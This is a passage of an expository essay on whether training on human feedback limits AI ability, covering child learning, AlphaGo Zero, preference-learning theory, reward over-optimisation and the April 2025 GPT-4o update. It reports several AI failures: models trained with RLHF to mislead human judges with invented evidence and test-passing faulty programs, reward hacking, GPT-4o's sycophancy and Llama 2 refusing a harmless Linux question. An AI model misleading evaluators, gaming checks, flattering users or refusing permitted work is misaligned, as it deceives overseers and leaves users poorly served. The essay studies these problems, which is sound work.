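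This is evidence against a very low ceiling, at which a learner improves only on the cases someone has corrected. It is weaker evidence that correction is powerful, because the children who said "wugs" had heard thousands of ordinary plurals and probably very few corrections of plurals. When one correction teaches a child a lot, it may be because the child already has a nearly complete rule that needs only a small adjustment. Gwern described feedback to GPT-3 in much the same way.

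### The infant who learns by acting

In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, denied that infants learn mainly by imitation. He said they wave their arms, move their eyes and make noises, and find out what happens, without anyone showing them how to move their eyes. In his view, animals never get examples of the right behaviour from nature, only events and their consequences, so a model trained to copy text lacks the foundation for everything else animals learn.

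There is good evidence that acting matters. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour, but the passengers did not. The passengers would not avoid an apparent drop, although they recovered after moving freely for some time.

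On this analogy, the ceiling depends on what the learner can discover from the world. A baby can learn that unsupported objects fall even if its parents know no physics. Human approval of a model's answer is a poor substitute for such experience, which is consistent with Silver and Sutton's argument about raters. We cannot tell from the analogy where the ceiling lies for a learner that has both approval and a great deal of text. The analogy also works best for skills whose results a baby can see at once, and less well for facts such as the date of the French Revolution, which a child cannot learn by moving its arms and watching what happens.

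Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation and reinforcement are less different than Sutton thinks. He called imitation learning "short horizon RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token (a word or part of a word). The model guesses the next token, and the guess is scored against the text. This is a fair description of the mechanics, but it does not remove Sutton's objection. The next word was already in the document before the model guessed, so the model learns what a writer did, not what its own action caused.

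### The child who learns from others

In the interview, Patel also objected that people learn many skills, such as hunting and preparing food, by copying their elders, because nobody could work out every step alone. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to trial and error.

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that these steps were obviously useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, while the children kept copying them. Copying lets children learn methods before they understand their purpose, but it also passes on the teacher's mistakes. An AI model that learns from human examples or ratings has the same problem.

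*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, describes language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know. It argues that children can do this too, but that they also experiment to find out what is true. The researchers tested the difference with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which is usually associated with a compass, and a round-bottomed teapot, which could be traced to make the circle. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time and an older model, text-davinci-003, only 9%.

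These figures support the distinction less well than the researchers suggest. Both models came from the same company and had learned mainly from text, so the jump from 9% to 76% shows that the older model's weakness was not a fixed limit of learning from text. Choosing from a written list also differs from discovering a use for a teapot by handling it.

If Gopnik's picture is right, a learner that only absorbs what others know would be limited to the knowledge of a whole culture. No teacher knows that much, so a model could still outdo any individual in breadth. To go further, it would need a way to discover things nobody has written down. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation can prepare a model to do this. He compared it to using fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

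### The pupil who surpasses the teacher

Pupils often become better than their teachers, which seems to be the simplest argument that human feedback does not limit AI to the ability of the people who give it. One well-documented case is a deaf boy whom Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport called Simon in *When Learners Surpass Their Models* (2004). He learned American Sign Language from his deaf parents, who had learned it late and made many mistakes. On the forms tested, his parents were right roughly 70% of the time on average, while Simon reached nearly 90% on most of them and signed about as well as children whose parents were fluent.

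Simon could learn the correct forms without anyone who signed better than his parents. If a parent signs something correctly 70% of the time and makes scattered errors otherwise, a child who uses each form as often as the parent does will also be right 70% of the time, but a child who always uses the most common form will be right every time. This works only when the errors are inconsistent, and the same condition applies to disagreements among the people who rate an AI model. If Simon's parents had always used the same wrong form, he could not have worked out the right one from their signing.

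Simon also had thousands of examples of signing, so he was not learning from his parents' approval alone. Most successful pupils have even more to learn from. A chess pupil wins and loses games, a mathematics student can check a proof and read books the teacher has never opened, and a young violinist can hear a wrong note. They would test learning from approval only if we took these things away. A chess pupil who never finished a game and only heard which of two moves the coach preferred might still play better than the coach, because the coach may recognise good moves without being able to find them. But that pupil could not find out if the coach's preferences were wrong.

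The pupil's own thinking may also add something. Turing compared minds to a pile of nuclear fuel. In most minds, he thought, an idea from outside produces on average less than one further idea, so the effect dies away. In a few, a single idea leads to a whole theory. If each idea leads to an average of 0.8 others, the total, including the original, is only five. If each leads to more than one, the process can continue indefinitely. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this way. Such a machine could go well beyond what its teacher had said, but it would still need a way to discard bad ideas, since false ideas can lead to new ones as easily as true ideas can.

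### How much language a child hears

Even where the analogies hold, children learn from far less language. In *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank put the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a child over a million years to hear at that rate.

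The gap may be due more to current methods than to language models in general. The best models in the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, learned from at most 100 million words. On the competition's tests, which mainly covered grammar and language understanding, they outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. In the 2024 round, scores rose with the amount of computation used in training. A model can therefore learn much more from a small collection of text by training on it repeatedly than by going through it once, although a child does not hear the same conversations again and again.

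The gap concerns the speed of learning rather than a ceiling, but it makes applying quantities from one case to the other risky. If a child needs one correction to fix a mistake, we can't infer whether a model needs one or 100,000. The amount of language each learner hears or reads also doesn't show how much feedback it gets, which is tiny by comparison in both cases.

### Bodies, memory and inheritance

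Children connect words to things they can see and touch. Turing considered giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them, but he did not think a body was essential. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate with each other. But Keller could feel and move, so her case doesn't show whether a learner can do without a body.

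Recent experiments suggest that sight can help a learner with some words even if it takes no action and nobody corrects it. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. But when the 2024 BabyLM Challenge invited models that learn from images and text together, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Bodily experience may matter more for physical skills than for grammar, in which case a model without it would hit a ceiling in some fields but not in others.

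Memory is a more practical difference between children and language models. In his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils. Each pupil makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next pupil, who has never touched the instrument. No child would learn to play that way, but Patel thought it resembled how people try to improve a language model by rewriting its prompt. A real pupil remembers yesterday's lesson and builds on it. Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn this way too, from a stream of experience that lasts for years.

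Training on human feedback does change a model lastingly, so this objection applies mainly to corrections that users make in conversation. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggested that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it stayed fixed. A system that saves and consults notes would be an example. Notes can store facts and procedures, but it is less obvious that they can store the feel of an instrument.

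Finally, children inherit something from evolution, and linguists have argued for decades about how much of it is specific to language. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives the standard example. From "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" a child could conclude that a question moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "can", to the front. But that rule turns "The boy who can swim will win" into "Can the boy who swim will win?" Children hardly ever make this mistake. Supporters of an inborn grammar say children hear too little decisive evidence to have learned the right rule.

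In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested the argument by training two kinds of neural network on about ten million words from conversations with children. Both learned the surface patterns well, but the questions they formed fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. Ordinary language models, which are trained on vastly more text, form such questions correctly. So children either bring something to the task that those networks lacked or get it from experience that the transcripts leave out.

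Children probably inherit good ways to learn rather than a large store of facts, which the human genome is too small to hold. It has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. Turing's proposal allowed for this, since the experimenter was to keep redesigning the child machine as well as teaching it. If a child machine stopped improving under one teacher, it might need a different design rather than a better teacher.

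## Can a learner become better than the people who judge it?

People can train a learner to do things they cannot do themselves if they can recognise success. Several judges together can also be more accurate than any one of them. Neither fact helps when all the judges undervalue the same good idea, and the best-known argument for a ceiling is based on that possibility.

### Judging before the results are in

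Silver and Sutton expect prejudgement to impose a ceiling because the ratings come before the results. An expert who scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has tried it is predicting how well it will work. If the model finds a strategy that works better than it looks, the expert will score it too low, and training will make the model use it less often.

In an invented example, a model can recommend two exercise plans for back pain. Plan X helps 70% of patients and plan Y helps 50%, but raters prefer Y three times out of four because it sounds more convincing. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that preference into a reward gap of about 1.1 in Y's favour. If the model starts by recommending each plan half the time, 60% of its patients improve. After training with β = 1, it recommends Y 75% of the time and 55% improve. With β = 0.25, it recommends Y 99% of the time and about 50% improve.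 Even a million more comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the raters' mistaken preference. If patients instead reported a month later whether their backs still hurt, the same training method would favour X.

Those reports would still be human feedback, but of the grounded kind that Silver and Sutton accept. They also suggest letting users' satisfaction adjust the reward over time, and their list of grounded signals includes "likes". In practice, prejudgement is a matter of degree. A programmer can run a program before rating it, and someone who laughs at a joke has already experienced the result that matters. This may be why Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling.

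Later in the chapter they drop the qualification and write that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The argument doesn't support this stronger claim, because raters can approve an idea that is new to everyone if they can see that it is good. For example, few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but most people can check with pencil and paper that 83 × 97 is 8,051.

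Raters may also misjudge the model's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater who prefers one path because they wrongly believe that the agent will act optimally after training. For example, a rater might correctly judge that a narrow mountain ridge is the best route for an expert climber. If the agent learns to prefer the ridge but remains a novice, the outcome could be catastrophic.

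### The evidence from Go and mathematics

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case in a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. He imagined using RLHF to train AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People would compare pairs of board positions and say which they liked better. A reward model would learn to imitate their "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

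He expected this to fail for two reasons. People may like positions that don't lead to a win, and the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model overrated by accident. The second problem leads to over-optimisation, which is a fault of the reward model, so only the first is a fault of the human judges.

Such judges, scoring on the spot, might well have marked down a famous move from the match with Lee. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played where it estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000. Some expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost to AlphaGo the previous year, would not have played the move himself, but he called it beautiful after thinking it over.

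AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used none. It started by playing random moves against itself. Before each move it searched ahead using a neural network, which DeepMind trained to predict the moves that the search chose and the eventual winner. The rules of Go determine who has won, so nobody had to judge a position. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human experts' moves. That network predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

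AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, did something comparable in mathematics. It writes proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the checker. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into the formal language beforehand, and some solutions took days of computing.

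These programs show that a learner trained with an automatic check can outperform the best human players, and nearly all contestants on a hard problem. They are weaker evidence that human judges would have limited the programs' performance, because DeepMind did not train a version on people's preferences for comparison. The network trained on expert moves learned to copy experts rather than to predict what they would approve of.

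Go and formal proofs also have checks that are easy to run and almost impossible to fool. Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for summarising an article or telling a joke, and wrote that nobody had yet convincingly achieved "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model at scale in an open domain. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted sixteen months later, Karpathy described language models that had developed strategies resembling reasoning through training on automatically verifiable rewards. His examples were mathematics and code puzzles, which did not answer his question about jokes and summaries.

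### Recognising what one cannot do

Karpathy still thought RLHF was useful, because people who would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips can pick the best of several. He called this the generator-discriminator gap, and it is a reason to doubt that the ceiling is low.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made RLHF well known with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One task was to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which the researchers could not see how to reward with a formula. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot practised against it, and the person then compared clips of the robot's newer attempts.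 After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

Comparing clips helped because none of the early ones showed a backflip. A judge who could only say whether the robot had succeeded would have said no every time, but a person comparing clips could prefer the one in which the robot leaned back a little further, and the attempts could improve from there. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later tried the same method with only 350 annotations, and its robot managed one backflip when the goal was as many as possible in eight seconds. That result is probably better evidence of how much feedback the method needs than of the limit of what it can achieve.

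Training on human judgement can even work better than training on an exact score. Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known true score, which they hid from learners trained on human choices. On some of these tasks, those learners did better than learners trained on the true score, possibly because people rewarded useful steps towards the goal that the score ignored.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found a similar weakness in hand-written rewards for drone stunts. The formulas agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for chance. Their method, which learns from comparisons, taught a real 220-gram drone to fly repeated loops and a vertical figure of eight, although a formula stood in for the human judges in part of the work. But a stunt is good if people like watching it, so its judges have little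 room to be wrong, unlike engineers judging whether a bridge will stand.

A backflip is easy to judge because it takes two seconds and success is plain to see. Judging a pension plan may be nearly as hard as making one, since both require a forecast of the next thirty years. Even within one field, the gap between the difficulty of judging and doing can narrow as the model improves. An amateur can easily tell a beginner's chess move from a master's but may have no idea which of two masters' moves is better.

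Under the RLHF formula, if raters choose the better of two answers only half the time, the reward gap is zero, training leaves the odds unchanged, and the model has reached its ceiling. If they choose it 52% of the time, the gap is about 0.08. It takes roughly 2,500 comparisons to be reasonably confident that they aren't just guessing, so learning is slow, but a developer who collects enough comparisons can still train the model toward better answers. If raters tend to prefer the worse answer, more training does harm, as with the plans for back pain.

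### Averaging the judges

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges it is right 92% of the time, and this approaches 100% as more judges are added. A reward model fitted to thousands of people's choices similarly pools their judgments, so it can judge better than any of them.

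Now suppose that 20% of the questions contain a trap that fools every judge, and that each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 77% of the time, and no number of judges can get past 80%. If each judge is wrong more often than right, a larger group does worse than a smaller one. For example, if each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

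Learners that copy people can also benefit from averaging. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate the moves in online chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000 and another only games by players rated up to 1,300, yet both could play at roughly 1,500. They reached this level only when the researchers set the temperature close to zero. At a normal temperature, a model that copies its sources faithfully makes their mistakes as often as they do, and its average result cannot exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, it plays the move those players would choose most often, which removes the mistakes that individuals make at random, much as Simon's signing became more consistent than his parents'.

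The method works only if the players' most common move is better, on average, than the moves of the best single player. If none of the players understands a certain kind of position, their most common move there may be a mistake. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, and the researchers thought its data was less varied. The gains were also modest by chess standards, since a grandmaster is rated around 2,500.

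Silver and Sutton give a historical version of the same problem. They imagine an agent trained to reason from human thoughts and expert answers. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and a thousand years ago in terms of God. Averaging more experts from the same period would not have helped. People moved beyond those explanations by running experiments and changing their minds based on the results. A ceiling set by today's raters may therefore rise as the raters learn, but they would have to learn from something other than their agreement with each other.

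Experts can also disagree in ways that have little to do with mistakes. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer on eight factors, using the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean the scores have nothing in common. The results ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists agreed least about suicide and self-harm, where one would most want reliable ratings, and most about attention disorders. Some scored consistently higher than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

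Interviews suggested that the differences were principled. One approach prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces only an arithmetic compromise. For example, one psychiatrist might score a firm referral to a crisis line at 5 and an open conversation at 1, while another does the reverse and both score a vague mixture of the two at 3. All three answers average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages would learn to score an answer that one expert considers excellent no higher than one that both consider mediocre.

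Three psychiatrists can't represent a whole profession, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so we don't know how much harm the averaging would do. But asking more psychiatrists seems unlikely to help. Finding out whether one approach leaves patients better off means tracking how the patients do. That is slow, and giving people in crisis different answers to see which works better would raise ethical problems.

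### What comparisons leave out

The problems so far come from judges who are wrong or who disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons can lead to a poor model even when the judge is never wrong and never tires. They assume that pretraining gives a model a fixed set of strategies for answering, that later training only teaches it when to use each one, and that the model cannot always tell in advance which strategy suits a question.

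Suppose a model has two strategies and cannot tell which questions suit which. Strategy A's answers are better by 1 point on 60% of questions, and strategy B's are better by 10 points on the other 40%. A perfect judge comparing their answers will prefer A's 60% of the time, so a method that picks whichever strategy wins more comparisons will choose A. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4 points per question.

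A better algorithm cannot fix this. If B's advantage were 1 point instead of 10, A would be better by 0.2 points on average, but the judge would make exactly the same choices. An algorithm trained only on those choices cannot distinguish the two situations, so whichever strategy it selects will be wrong in one of them. More comparisons and more computing power would not help, so this is a true ceiling.

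By the general theorem, for any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some goal on which the method falls short of the best model it could have produced. The factor by which it falls short grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so four times as many strategies would double the guaranteed shortfall. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that the goals people care about are like that.

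A less reliable judge can help. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula will choose an answer that is 10 points better almost every time, but one that is 1 point better only 73% of the time. Over all questions, A then wins only 0.6 × 73%, or 44%, of the time. The method correctly chooses B because the judge is less consistent when the difference is small. Earlier research found that RLHF can learn the best behaviour if judges follow this formula. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers can't check whether real raters do, and they prove that the problem returns if the pattern of inconsistency is somewhat different.

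They propose collecting some scores as well. If the judge occasionally says how much better an answer is, or flags the really bad ones, the method can avoid most of the loss with very few scores relative to the number of comparisons. The ceiling therefore applies to preference comparisons, not to human feedback in general. Developers may already have part of the missing information in the strength-of-preference ratings they commonly discard.

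Zhao and colleagues suspect that this explains why RLHF has improved reasoning less than automatic checks have. Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping to rework an earlier step. Most of the backtracking they found in DeepSeek's R1 served no purpose, but a model that can't detect its own mistakes may do best to recheck often. Rechecking only lengthens the answer to an easy question, so a rater will tend to prefer a direct answer there, but it may save the solution to a hard one. Backtracking would then resemble strategy B, which usually loses by a little but sometimes wins by a lot.

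One test of this idea used 50 questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. An AI model acting as the rater preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This shows a preference about style, but it doesn't show that RLHF would make a model reason worse. Backtracking helps mainly by making more answers correct, and the test removed that benefit by using only correct answers. Human raters may also be more or less patient with backtracking than the AI rater was.

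### Approving more wrong answers

When judges cannot easily check an answer, a model can raise its score by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. They then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. For the reading task, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per answer.

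For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements on the same kind of task and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had seen that people usually check programs with a couple of simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

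RLHF made people approve of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The researchers also counted how often people accepted the wrong answer when the model was wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
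| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. But the models had learned to invent evidence that sounded authoritative and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the earlier versions sometimes contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58%, but people usually caught it with their first test.

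*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll on the ICLR Blogposts site, casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal practice. The critics examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answers to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passages at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper had not mentioned it.

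The critics then reran the version with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The figures in the table may be inflated, but nobody has measured by how much, because the critics did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. They still consider the danger plausible.

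Together, the two studies suggest that much depends on how well the reward can track the truth. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The critics' model learned to answer better from a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences once both models could see the passage.

For each reading question, three to five people with no time limit had decided the answer. Wen and colleagues treated that answer as correct and measured the three-minute judges against it. Any ceiling those hurried judges impose is lower than the one careful readers of the same passages would set.

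## Does more training against human ratings keep improving a model?

Training a model harder against a fixed set of human ratings usually improves it for a while and then makes it worse, even though its score from the reward model trained on those ratings keeps rising. New ratings can partly correct the reward model errors that cause this over-optimisation, so the peak is not necessarily a ceiling.

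### Why reward and quality separate

Some of a reward model's errors are random. If these errors vary as widely as the real differences in quality between answers, an answer that scores 2 points above average will be only about 1 point better than average, because the rest of its score is luck. Picking high-scoring answers still means picking better ones, so random errors make training less efficient without making the model worse.

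The reward model's errors do more damage on answers unlike those it was trained on. Suppose labellers compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it left less out. The reward model might learn to add a point for every 100 words, which works well for answers of that length. But training against this reward model then makes the answers longer, and a 2,000-word answer gets 20 points for its length even though readers would find it too long.

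### Measuring the peak

To find the peak, a researcher has to know the true quality of a model's answers at every stage of training, which would take far too many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers to score higher on the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

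They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, so the language model itself never changes. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured the distance d from the starting model, which is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed a simple formula for each method:

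best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. (This β is unrelated to the drift penalty in the RLHF formula.)

The first formula gives a maximum gain of α²/(4β), at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to zero by d = 10. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers, and nobody would ever see this peak. If β is 0.2 instead, the peak falls to 1.25 and moves to d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers.

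Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results when they tried 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which made the gold score peak higher and at a greater distance. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not help. The penalty for drift, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, stopped training earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers could have achieved the same result by stopping sooner.

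Skipping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before such methods finish one pass through their training data.

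Lambert describes an earlier test that used real people's preferences, which experiments with a gold model cannot capture. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Because both halves came from the same pool of judgements, this test would miss any mistake the labellers shared, such as approving a persuasive wrong answer.

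### What more computing power bought

A developer with a larger budget can sample more answers, use more prompts or build a bigger reward model. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested all three on more than 20 models from the Chinese GLM family. Their reward models learned from human preferences and from labels marking answers to maths and coding problems as correct or incorrect, so the results do not isolate the effect of human feedback.

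Before RLHF, their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it reached these averages:

| Answers sampled per prompt | Reward model with 9 billion parameters | Reward model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

With four answers sampled per prompt, using the larger reward model raised the score by 1.2 points. Sampling four times as many answers with that reward model added almost nothing. Adding prompts did not help much either. During a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but mathematics and coding scores improved early and then nearly levelled off.

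The benefits were also uneven. Bigger reward models helped most in fields where answers could be marked right or wrong, and least where the signal came from human preferences. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced better results than the larger one, and sampling 16 answers made the model worse. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

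Their most worrying result for anyone relying on RLHF is that larger language models gained less from it. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest language model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger model gained less. But a better model has less room to improve, and the 200-billion-parameter model was also trained with a much smaller reward model. Scaling up the reward model along with the language model might have produced a larger gain.

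Some of the plateau probably came from the training algorithm. Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers improved performance much more than training the language model against the same reward model. The reward model could therefore identify better answers than the language model had learned to produce reliably. The reward models also kept improving as the researchers added more varied questions. Both results suggest that human feedback itself was not the limit.

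Prompt quality can also matter. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce. If so, adding ordinary ones may dilute them.

### Reward, training and usefulness

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) attributes such disappointing results to "objective mismatch". The reward model is judged by how well it predicts labellers' choices, the language model by the reward it receives, and the finished product by benchmarks or users' opinions. Improving on one of these measures does not guarantee improvement on the next.

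Reward models typically predict 60–75% of the human choices held back for testing. A reward model that reaches 75% could still be worse to train against than a less accurate one if its mistakes are easier to exploit. Engineers also commonly treat a rising reward during the language model's training as a sign of progress and spend extra computing power looking for runs in which it rises smoothly, which can make over-optimisation more likely.

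One of their examples is a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. Rewarding the model for safe answers had apparently made it refuse a question that had nothing to do with safety. Direct preference optimisation combines the reward and the language model, which removes one possible mismatch, but the preferences may still differ from what users need.

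Despite its title, this position paper does not measure a level at which progress stops. It gives good reasons not to take a rising reward as proof of a better model, and it proposes repairs, including better tests of reward models and retraining on feedback from users. In his later textbook, Lambert calls it inaccurate to blame the training method alone for refusals like Llama 2's, because the developers' data guidelines also set the balance between safety and helpfulness. He adds that such refusals have since become less common.

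### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A mismatch of this kind reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Its tests before release generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the concerns of some expert testers,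 who said the model felt slightly off.

The users in the trial apparently did prefer the new version, so a reward model that predicted their reactions more accurately would have made the same mistake. With the 2,000-word answers, by contrast, the reward model was wrong about what people would prefer. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would still be human feedback, but collected later. Silver and Sutton count users' "likes" among grounded signals, but someone who has just received a flattering answer about quitting a job hasn't yet found out whether quitting was wise.

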